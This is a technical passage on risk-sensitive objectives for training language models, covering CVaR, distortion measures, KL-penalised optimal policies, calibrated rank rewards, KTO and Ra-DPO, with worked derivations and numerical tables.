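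The CVaR term uses the tail formula above. The quantile term uses a network trained to predict the quantiles of the return that remains from each state. Unlike CVaR, a quantile of the total return satisfies a recursive equation that links one state to the next, so the network can learn from every step of every episode.

Each episode starts with a random quantile level $b$ and the network's prediction of the return at that level. After every step, the algorithm subtracts the reward just received from this prediction and finds the level at which the network predicts the remainder from the new state. An unexpectedly good step lowers the level, since a worse continuation is now enough to reach the original prediction, and a bad step raises it. In the simplest version, an action gets a push of $b$ if the outcome meets the prediction at the current level and $-(1-b)$ if it falls short, so successful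 episodes also contribute a small positive push.

Luo and Delage tested adding quantile gradients to the CVaR gradient on three control problems, with 20 episodes per update and 10 random seeds. In a maze, the shortest route to the goal crosses a cell whose reward has the same mean as the others, −1, but a standard deviation of 30. A policy that maximises CVaR at 0.1 should take a longer route that avoids this cell. Training with the plain CVaR gradient failed to produce a reasonable policy, because the left tail of returns was flat while the policy explored. Return capping, which replaces returns above a fixed threshold with the threshold, achieved high returns but did not settle on the safe route for every seed. Adding quantile gradients quickly produced a stable, risk-averse policy.

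In the second problem, a spacecraft could land on the left or the right, and landing on the right added large, zero-mean noise to the reward. Only the combined method almost always landed on the left, and it had the highest CVaR at 0.2. In the third, a controller had to balance a pendulum while staying out of a region with noisy rewards. The plain CVaR gradient learned to avoid the region but improved slowly, while the combined method achieved high returns and strong risk aversion.

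These results support the view that wasted samples limit CVaR training, since the combined method keeps the objective and changes only the estimate. Luo and Delage do not prove that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, although letting $\omega$ shrink to zero restores the convergence properties of the plain method. They also ran no experiments with language models. A reward model usually scores only the finished response, so the network would have to predict low quantiles of that score from a partial text, and its early predictions could be as unreliable as the tail estimates they supplement.

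## Which policy each objective leads to

If each response to a prompt has a fixed reward and there is no penalty or constraint on the policy, always giving the response with the highest reward maximises every distortion measure. That policy's reward is certain, so its value under any $g$ is the highest reward. No policy can have a higher value, because a weighted average of quantiles cannot exceed the largest of them. The same policy also maximises the entropic measure and the mean minus variance. Value-at-risk at 0.1 is also maximised by any other policy that gives the best response more than 90% of the time.

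Worst-of-2 and best-of-2 produced very different advantages for the policy whose responses have rewards −4, 0, 1 and 3, but both objectives are highest when the policy always gives the response with reward 3. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about an earlier method that trained models for best-of-$N$ without a KL penalty, calling its optimal solution degenerate and unsuitable when the model has to keep its other abilities.

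Risk sensitivity over responses can change the result of training only if there is a KL penalty, the reward is noisy, responses to different prompts share parameters, or training stops before reaching the optimum.

### Noise, shared parameters and the path of training

Suppose a coding agent can submit a safe patch, which earns a reward of 1, or a risky patch, which earns 3 if it works and 0 if it fails. Chance events decide whether the risky patch works, and it works half the time. Its mean reward is 1.5 and its worst-of-2 value is 0.75, so the mean objective favours the risky patch and the worst-of-2 objective favours the safe one.

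If the risky patch works only one time in five, its mean reward is 0.6 but its best-of-2 value is 1.08, slightly above the safe patch's 1. Choosing between the patches with a coin flip raises the best-of-2 value to 1.22, because the two draws often include one safe patch and one risky one. In *Preference-centric Bandits*, Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) prove the general result for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. With a convex distortion, some single option is always optimal, but for every strictly concave distortion there is at least one set of options for which a mixture is better than any single option.

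Whether mixing policies helps also depends on the kind of noise in the rewards. If every reward is 0 or 1, an increasing $g$ ranks policies by their success rate alone, so mixing cannot help. But mixing can increase a measure of spread even with these rewards. In *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), two options succeed with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and an equal mixture of them has the largest Gini deviation.

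Bhole and colleagues apply the risk attitude to a system's transitions from one state to the next. They show that risk-sensitive and ordinary control are the same if the transitions are deterministic, even with a KL penalty on the policy. Text generation has deterministic transitions, so this form of risk aversion would make no difference to a language model with fixed rewards. A distortion measure over sampled responses also covers the randomness of the policy's own choices, so the risk attitude can matter when there is a KL penalty.

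Shared parameters have an effect similar to noise. If one method solves 60% of a set of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of problem, it must choose between the methods with the same probabilities on every problem. The mean and worst-of-2 objectives both lead it to use the first method every time, for a success rate of 0.6. Best-of-2 leads it to use the first method 60% of the time, and at least one of two attempts then succeeds with probability 0.76.

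The risk attitude can also affect which policy training reaches. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, built a bandit problem with 100 options and fixed rewards. The best option had a reward of 1, and a separate peak had a reward of 0.6. The policy started narrowly concentrated around the lower peak, to imitate a pretrained model with strong initial biases. When trained on the mean, its reward stayed at 0.6. When trained on the risk-seeking entropic measure, its reward reached 1 if $\lambda$ was −4 or lower, although both objectives have the same optimum.

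A smaller case shows the mechanism. A policy has three possible responses, with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0 and probabilities 0.01, 0.8 and 0.19. Their advantages under the mean are 0.51, 0.11 and −0.49. If each response has its own adjustable score in a softmax, one step changes each score in proportion to probability times advantage, which is 0.005, 0.088 and −0.093. The common response's score rises far more than the best one's, and the best response's probability falls. With the entropic measure at $\lambda=-8$, the products are 0.028, −0.004 and −0.024, so only the best response's score rises.

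Jiang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently risk-seeking update always makes the best response more likely, but that the improvement shrinks if $\lambda$ becomes too negative. The lower peak, which they describe as a local optimum that traps the mean objective, is strictly speaking a plateau. Moving probability from the option with reward 0.6 to the one with reward 1 always raises the mean, but the best option is so rare that the gradient towards it is tiny.

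### The optimal policy with a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the policy's rewards keep a distribution with good and bad tails. With the penalty outside the risk measure, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \rho_g(R) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

To find its stationary points, we differentiate with respect to the probability of each response and add a multiplier $\nu$ to keep the probabilities summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does this for the mean. For a distortion measure, the transformed reward $h(r)$ takes the place of $r$, because $h$ is the rate at which the measure changes with a response's probability. This gives

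$$h(r(x,y)) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\nu=0,$$

and therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{h_{\pi^*}(r(x,y))}{\beta}\right).$$

The subscript on $h$ shows that $h$ depends on the policy's own reward distribution. For the mean, $h(r)=r$ up to a constant, and the formula gives the optimal policy directly. For other distortions, the policy appears on both sides of the equation, so a solution is a fixed point. If we compute $h$ from that policy's reward distribution and use it to reweight the reference policy, we get the same policy back.

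For CVaR, the fixed point is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\min(r,q)/(\alpha\beta)}$, where $q$ is the policy's own reward quantile at level $\alpha$. Below $q$, this reweights responses as strongly as the mean objective would with a KL penalty of $\alpha\beta$, which is only 0.03 at $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.3$. Above $q$, all responses get the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had under the reference policy.

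### Why risk aversion can create several optima

A risk-averse distortion measure, for which $g$ is convex, is a convex function of the policy's probabilities. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two policies answers. The probability that the reward exceeds $t$ is then the average of the two policies' probabilities. Because $g$ is convex, its value at this average is at most the average of its values at the two probabilities. Integrating over $t$ shows that the mixture's value is at most the average of the two policies' values. For example, a policy that always succeeds has a worst-of-2 value of 1, and one that always fails has a value of 0. An equal mixture has a value of 0.25, below their average of 0.5, because both draws must succeed.

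A convex function can have separate peaks at different corners of the policy space. Adding the KL term, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which is strictly concave, pushes the sum towards a single peak near the reference policy. The sum may have one local maximum or several, depending on $\beta$.

A risk-seeking distortion measure is concave. For example, the same mixture has a best-of-2 value of 0.75, which is above the average of 0.5. The sum of a concave function and a strictly concave one is strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximum. This also holds for the mean, which is linear, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of that case. The entropic measure is also convex when risk-averse and concave when risk-seeking.

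These results are about the probabilities of responses. Those probabilities depend on a neural network's parameters in complicated ways, so training can stall even when the objective has a single maximum.

### An example with success and failure

Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $p$ be the policy's success rate. Every distortion measure then equals $g(p)$, and the fixed-point equation becomes

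$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{g'(p)}{\beta}.$$

The table gives the solutions for a reference success rate of 0.05 and $\beta=0.3$. They were calculated for this example, not taken from a published experiment.

| Objective | $g'(p)$ | Local maxima | Where gradient ascent from the reference policy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-2 | $2(1-p)$ | 0.54 | 0.54 |
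| Worst-of-2 | $2p$ | 0.085 and 0.97 | 0.085 |

Under worst-of-2, a success counts only if the other draw also succeeds. At a success rate of 0.05, the other draw usually fails, so the measure's slope with respect to the success rate is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the mean and 1.9 for best-of-2. The KL penalty soon offsets this small gain. The objective reaches a local peak of 0.004 at a success rate of 0.085, falls to −0.008 near 0.35, and then climbs to 0.109 at 0.97. The best policy under worst-of-2 succeeds far more often than the best policy under the mean, but gradient ascent from the reference policy does not reach it.

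A developer could get past the dip by training on the mean first, which would bring the success rate to about 0.60. Worst-of-2 training would then raise it to 0.97. Lowering $\beta$ below about 0.25 also works, because the lower peak then disappears. When $\beta$ is above about 0.37, the upper peak disappears, and even the best policy under worst-of-2 stays close to the reference policy.

Optimising best-of-2 gives a slightly lower success rate than optimising the mean because, once more than half of the draws succeed, another success raises best-of-2 by less than it raises the mean. If the penalty keeps the success rate below one half, best-of-2 gives the higher rate. At $\beta=0.5$, the success rate is 0.38 for best-of-2, 0.28 for the mean and 0.064 for worst-of-2.

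### Ranking rewards under the reference policy

The fixed point is hard to work with because $h$ changes whenever the policy does. Balashankar and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by measuring each response's rank under the reference policy, which does not change. They aim to train a model whose responses will go through a known selection procedure, such as best-of-$N$. They maximise its win rate, or how often its selected response beats one that the reference policy produces through the same procedure, with a KL penalty on the policy itself.

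Their theorem gives the same kind of fixed point as above, with the derivative of the win rate in place of $h$. Balashankar and colleagues reject alternating between updating the policy and updating this derivative, because the calculation is intractable for real models and may not converge to the optimum.

They instead define a calibrated reward, the probability that a response beats a fresh response $z$ from the reference policy, with ties counting half:

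$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z)<r(x,y)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(r(x,z)=r(x,y)\big), \qquad z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

If the four-reward policy is the reference policy, its responses have calibrated rewards of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Once we choose a fixed function $\Phi$ to apply to these ranks, the optimal policy again has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\Phi(C(x,y))/\beta}.$$

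Any reinforcement learning method that optimises the mean can then treat $\Phi(C)$ as an ordinary reward. This removes the multiple peaks of a risk-averse objective, but the result is only as good as the choice of $\Phi$.

To choose $\Phi$, Balashankar and colleagues treat responses as continuous, with no ties. Reference responses then have ranks spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model, which reduces the fixed point to a problem in one dimension. Let $F(u)$ be the probability that the trained policy's response has a rank of at most $u$. The best transformations have the slopes

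$$\Phi'_{\text{best-of-}N}(u) = N^2\big[u\,F(u)\big]^{N-1}, \qquad \Phi'_{\text{worst-of-}N}(u) = N^2\big[(1-u)(1-F(u))\big]^{N-1}.$$

One factor in each slope comes from the distortion, and for best-of-$N$ it is $g'(1-F) = N F^{N-1}$. The other factor, $N u^{N-1}$, comes from the opponent, since a response of rank $u$ beats the best of $N$ reference responses with probability $u^N$. The best-of-$N$ transformation is steep near the top ranks, and the worst-of-$N$ transformation near the bottom. A developer can solve these equations numerically for a given $N$ and $\beta$, then use the result with any prompt.

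The same simplification lets us calculate the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence without training a model. With $\Phi(u)=u$, $\beta=0.3$ and no selection procedure, the policy wins 73.7% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 0.36. For best-of-4, Balashankar and colleagues found that the fixed-point transformation gave the best trade-off and that $e^{10u}$ was almost as good. For worst-of-4, $-e^{-10u}$ was close to the best. The functions $u$ and $\log u$, which are optimal or nearly optimal without a selection procedure, did worse in both cases.

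They then tested the exponential transformations on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, using dialogue data for helpfulness and harmlessness and Reddit posts for summarisation. They drew 100 reference responses per prompt to estimate the ranks, trained with PPO at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.09, and plotted win rate against KL divergence. The best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than that of the best existing method for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries. The worst-of-4 win rate for harmlessness was up to 5% higher, which matters if an attacker resamples until the model gives an unsafe answer.

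The larger PaLM-2 model that judged these comparisons agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. Some of the gain may also come from calibration alone, since the method already had a better trade-off than its rivals on both dialogue tasks with $\Phi(u)=u$ and no selection procedure. Estimating ranks from 100 samples limits how precisely the method can treat the tail. Under Balashankar and colleagues' error bound, a rank can be wrong by up to 0.136 at 95% confidence, which is more than the full width of the worst tenth.

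Ranks remove the arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley-Terry rewards, but they also remove the size of the gaps between responses. If the response at −4 scored −400 instead, its calibrated reward would still be 0.125. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends win rate as a target because people supply only comparisons, which makes the expected numerical reward somewhat artificial. That is a good reason to distrust small differences in score, but a weaker reason to ignore gaps when the lowest-ranked response is clumsy on one prompt and dangerous on another.

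### What happens to response diversity

The fixed-point equation determines how the relative odds of any two responses change:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{h(r_1)-h(r_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Under every distortion measure, responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as they had under the reference policy. None of these objectives rewards variety for its own sake, so if the reference policy produces many paraphrases of one idea and few examples of another, training won't correct the imbalance between equally good responses.

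The table shows how the objectives treat responses with different rewards. The reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25, and $\beta$ is 2. The figures in the table also come from solving the fixed-point equation.

| Objective | Probability of −4 | Of 0 | Of 1 | Of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.019 | 0.138 | 0.227 | 0.617 |
| Worst-of-2 | 0.001 | 0.065 | 0.165 | 0.769 |
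| Best-of-2 | 0.105 | 0.159 | 0.207 | 0.530 |
| CVaR at 0.4, starting from the reference policy | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.437 | 0.437 |

Best-of-2 gives the most varied policy because one poor draw does little harm if the other is good. This policy produces the response scored −4 five times as often as the policy from the mean objective, so some of the extra variety is unwelcome to a user who sees only one response. Worst-of-2 concentrates on the best response because the weaker response in each pair determines the score.

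CVaR nearly eliminates the worst response and leaves those at 1 and 3 equally likely, which is useful if the difference between good answers is mostly a matter of taste. This policy is the lower of two local maxima, with an objective value of −0.12. The other gives the response at 3 about 90% of the time and has a value of 0.43. Gradient ascent from the reference policy does not reach it because $h$ stays flat between 1 and 3 along the whole path. The diversity that a CVaR-trained model retains may therefore depend on where training started as well as on $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

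## Risk attitudes in losses trained directly on preference data

DPO learns from stored pairs of responses, so it has no sampled rewards to apply a distortion measure to. It scores responses only by the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which comes from the policy.

Sampling fresh responses and distorting their implicit rewards would not help. The average implicit reward of the policy's own responses is

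$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Maximising the implicit reward would push the policy away from the reference policy in any direction, whether or not the responses improved. This reward reflects people's preferences only to the extent that the policy has already fitted the stored pairs.

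A risk attitude therefore has to enter somewhere else. KTO (2024) puts it in the shape of the loss on each example, and Ra-DPO (2025) puts it in a penalty on next-token probabilities. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of DPO that guards against differences between users' preferences and those in the dataset.

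### KTO's value function

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs no pairs. It trains on single responses that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable. It borrows prospect theory's reference point between gains and losses and applies it to the log-ratio

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

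The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. The value of an example is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable},\end{cases}$$

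and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ applies. Here $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off on either side of the reference point. In practice its effect resembles that of $\beta$ in DPO.

Estimating $z_0$ properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased, but it needs only one extra pass through the model. KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant during training, so $z_0$ only changes how much each example contributes to the gradient.

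The slope of $\sigma(s)$ is $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$. With $z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$, each training step therefore moves the parameters along

$$\pm\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with a plus sign for desirable responses and a minus sign for undesirable ones. The table compares this weight with DPO's. The first column is $\beta z$ for KTO and, for DPO, the margin by which the implicit reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one.

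| Position | KTO weight, divided by $\beta\lambda_y$ | DPO weight, divided by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Unlike DPO, KTO gives the most weight to examples near the reference point and almost none to those far from it on either side. An undesirable response 5 above the reference point is the worst kind of failure in this dataset, because the policy has made it much more likely, yet it gets less than 3% of the weight of an undesirable response at the reference point. CVaR instead gives the most weight to the worst outcomes, where its transformed reward is steepest.

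Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because human feedback contains mistakes and a desirable response with a very low log-ratio may have the wrong label. But KTO can also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. If the policy underfits, they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

KTO also differs from DPO when feedback is contradictory. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the only two responses, 60% of annotators prefer $a$, and the reference policy makes $b$ 100 times as likely as $a$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best DPO policy multiplies the odds of $a$ by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}\approx 58$, so it still gives $b$ more often. With $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$, every KTO update on the full set of labels moves probability towards $a$. The majority's preference therefore has more influence under KTO, which is useful if the disagreement is noise but less useful if the minority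 has a real need.

### What KTO keeps from prospect theory

KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and S-shaped value curve, which is concave for gains and convex for losses. In prospect theory, this shape makes people risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace Kahneman and Tversky's power function with the logistic function because the power function's exponent makes training numerically unstable.

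*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* drops probability weighting, on the grounds that people do not see the full distribution of a language model's outputs. KTO therefore transforms outcomes but not probabilities, so it is not a distortion measure. Two responses with the same label, log-ratio and reference point get the same weight, however rare that outcome is.

Loss aversion is optional in KTO. The default weights are $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$, which make the value function symmetric around the reference point, whereas prospect theory weights losses by a factor of 2.25. KTO's weights depend on whether a response is labelled desirable or undesirable, not on whether its log-ratio is above or below the reference point, so a desirable response that has become less likely still gets $\lambda_D$.

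In practice the weights mostly correct for unequal numbers of examples. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15. A ratio above 1 gives gains more total weight than losses, the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest giving losses more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad outputs matters more.

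The DPO loss fits the same framework. Its reference point is the implicit reward of the rejected response, and its value function, $\log\sigma$, is concave everywhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues call such losses human-aware and argue that their resemblance to human biases partly explains their success. To test this, they compared DPO and an offline variant of PPO with two methods outside the family, on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The four methods also differ in many ways besides the shape of their value functions.

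Ethayarajh and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by changing one part of KTO at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Loss | GSM8K (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, $\lambda_D=1$ | 53.5 | 52.6 |
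| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a value function that is concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line as the value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, $\lambda_D=2$ | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, $\lambda_D=0.5$ | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The concave version performs about as well as DPO, so KTO's advantage here seems to come largely from the convex part of the curve, which reduces the weight of the worst-fitting examples. The collapse of the straight-line version, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call risk-neutral, is weak evidence against risk neutrality. A straight line never levels off, so training can keep lowering the log-probability of undesirable responses without limit. The ordinary average reward does not have this problem if the rewards are bounded.

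Human judges also preferred KTO. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 214 prompts with the dataset's own answers, and chose the model's 72.9% of the time after KTO and 62.1% after DPO. In a larger test with GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. In another experiment, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. These results support KTO as a way to use cheap, unpaired feedback, but they don't measure how bad the worst responses are.

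### Static and nested measures

KTO treats a response as a single outcome, as a static risk measure does. Ra-DPO, which Zhang and colleagues developed, starts from a nested measure, which applies at every token to the value of what may come next:

$$\rho(G) = \rho_0\Big(G_0+\rho_1\big(G_1+\dots+\rho_{T-1}(G_{T-1}+\rho_T(G_T))\dots\big)\Big),$$

where $G_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and each $\rho_t$ is a risk measure.

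For example, suppose each response from the policy with equally likely rewards of −4, 0, 1 and 3 has two tokens. The first token is A or B, each with probability 1/2. After A the reward is −4 or 1, and after B it is 0 or 3. When two values are equally likely, the lower of two draws is the smaller value with probability 3/4, so worst-of-2 gives A a value of $0.75\times(-4)+0.25\times 1=-2.75$ and B a value of 0.75. Applying worst-of-2 again to these two values gives −1.875, while applying it once to the whole response gives −1.375.

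The nested value also depends on how the outcomes are arranged. If A leads to −4 or 3 and B leads to 0 or 1, the distribution of final rewards is the same, but the nested value is −1.625. Two policies with identical reward distributions can therefore have different nested values, depending on how early in a response its reward is determined.

Nested measures can also become extremely cautious. Applying CVaR at level $\alpha$ to each of $T$ tokens can amount to averaging over only $\alpha^T$ of the responses. For 200 tokens, this share is 13% at $\alpha=0.99$ and less than one in a billion at $\alpha=0.9$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 at every token could therefore be far too cautious for a developer who wants to protect against the worst tenth of responses.

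Zhang and colleagues prefer nested measures because the optimal policy then depends only on the current state, whereas under a static measure it may depend on the whole history. This matters less for language models than for robots, because a language model's state is the whole text so far, which already contains the history. Nested measures still avoid the changes of plan in the Allais example.

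In preference training, people usually judge only whole responses. Zhao, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, prove that both static and nested objectives based on quantiles can work with a single reward per episode. Ra-DPO builds on their approach. It defines the state $s_t$ as the prompt and all tokens before position $t$, and uses the recursion

$$\tilde Q(s_t,y_t) = \Phi\big(\tilde V(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad \tilde V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[\tilde Q(s_t,y_t)\big],$$

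where $\Phi$ is the risk measure and $\tilde V$ at the end of the response equals the total reward. Once the policy has chosen a token, the next state is certain. For $\Phi$ to have any effect, it must therefore range over a token that the policy has not yet chosen, and in the final loss it ranges over the next token.

### From token-level DPO to Ra-DPO

At each position, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so its full next-token distribution is available without sampling. Token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO), introduced in 2024, uses these distributions to measure how far the trained policy has drifted from the reference policy. At each position in a stored response, it computes the KL divergence of the reference policy's next-token distribution from the trained policy's. The sum over all positions is the sequential KL divergence.

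Ra-DPO replaces the average inside each of these divergences with a risk measure. The derivation follows that of DPO, with tokens in place of responses. For a KL-penalised objective at one position, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(z\mid s_t) = \frac{1}{Z(s_t)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s_t)\,e^{\tilde Q(s_t,z)/\beta},$$

so $\tilde Q(s_t,z)=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(s_t)$. Zhang and colleagues define the risk-aware advantage of a token as its $\tilde Q$ minus the risk measure of $\tilde Q$ over tokens drawn from the reference policy. The $Z$ terms cancel, because adding a constant to every outcome shifts the risk measure by the same constant. The advantages of the tokens in a response then add up to

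$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}\right).$$

They rewrite the second part using what they call the sequential risk ratio:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(z\mid s_t)}\right).$$

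If $\Phi$ is the mean, $D$ is the sequential KL divergence. $D$ applies the risk measure separately at each position and adds the results, so it does not have the extreme caution of a nested CVaR.

Let $u$ be the usual DPO margin and let $\delta=\beta D(x,y_l)-\beta D(x,y_w)$. The first version of the loss, Ra-DPO1, is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(u-\delta)\big].$$

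The second version, Ra-DPO2, multiplies the new term by a coefficient $c$ and treats the ratio for the preferred response as a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(u-c\,\delta_2)\big],\qquad \delta_2=\beta D(x,y_l)-\mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D(x,y_w)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that no gradient passes through the term.

### The gradient

Since the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, the chain rule gives

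$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_1 = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta-u)\,(\nabla_\theta u-\nabla_\theta\delta)\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues print the weight as $\delta-u$, without the sigmoid. That would be the gradient of $\tfrac12(u-\delta)^2$, and following it would pull every margin back to zero. At the start of training the margin is zero, so the printed weight is zero and the policy would never move, whereas the correct weight is 0.5. At a margin of 2, the printed weight is −2 and the correct weight is 0.12. Their pseudocode differentiates the loss itself, so the error may not have affected the experiments.

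The gradient also explains why there are two versions. Training on the first loss moves the parameters along

$$\sigma(\delta-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta u-\beta\nabla_\theta D(x,y_l)+\beta\nabla_\theta D(x,y_w)\big].$$

It lowers the risk ratio along the rejected response but raises it along the preferred one, so part of the update encourages drift. In the second version the last term disappears, and the direction becomes

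$$\sigma(c\,\delta_2-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta u-c\,\beta\nabla_\theta D(x,y_l)\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues made this change to keep training stable.

### Drift, not harm

Ra-DPO applies its risk measure to the log-ratio of the reference policy to the trained policy. This log-ratio contains no score for how good or harmful a token is, even if the next token is a dose of medicine that would be dangerous, such as 4000 mg.

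| Next token | Reference policy | Trained policy | Log-ratio of reference to trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 4000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 |

The average log-ratio under the reference policy is 0.14. If $\Phi$ instead averages only the highest tenth, it selects the dangerous dose and gives 1.61. When this position occurs in a rejected response, the new term in Ra-DPO2 pushes the probability of 4000 back up. The preference part of the loss may push it down, as a doctor would want, but the risk term works against this.

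The derivation is also inconsistent about which tail $\Phi$ selects. To get from the sum of advantages to the sequential risk ratio, Zhang and colleagues move a minus sign inside $\Phi$. This is correct for a mean, but for CVaR it switches the tail. With $\Phi$ as the average of the lowest tenth, the original expression $-\Phi(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ gives 1.61 in the example, while the rewritten one gives −0.34. Lowering the second value would add to the drift by making the token 200, which has already gained the most, even more likely.

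The CVaR formula in the paper's appendix averages the highest values, which makes the final expression a sensible measure of drift, but the expression does not match the derivation. The derivation also takes $\beta$ outside $\Phi$. CVaR allows this, but the entropic measure does not, because rescaling its outcomes changes its degree of risk aversion.

Zhang and colleagues designed Ra-DPO to keep the policy from losing the reference policy's reasoning ability, and they acknowledge that the method may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity. In Ra-DPO, "risk-averse" means averse to large local departures from the reference policy. If the reference policy already gives dangerous answers, staying close to it preserves them.

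### What the Ra-DPO experiments found

Zhang and colleagues measured drift with the sequential KL divergence, and also measured reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Their CVaR settings ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.01 to 0.05 under the formula in their appendix.

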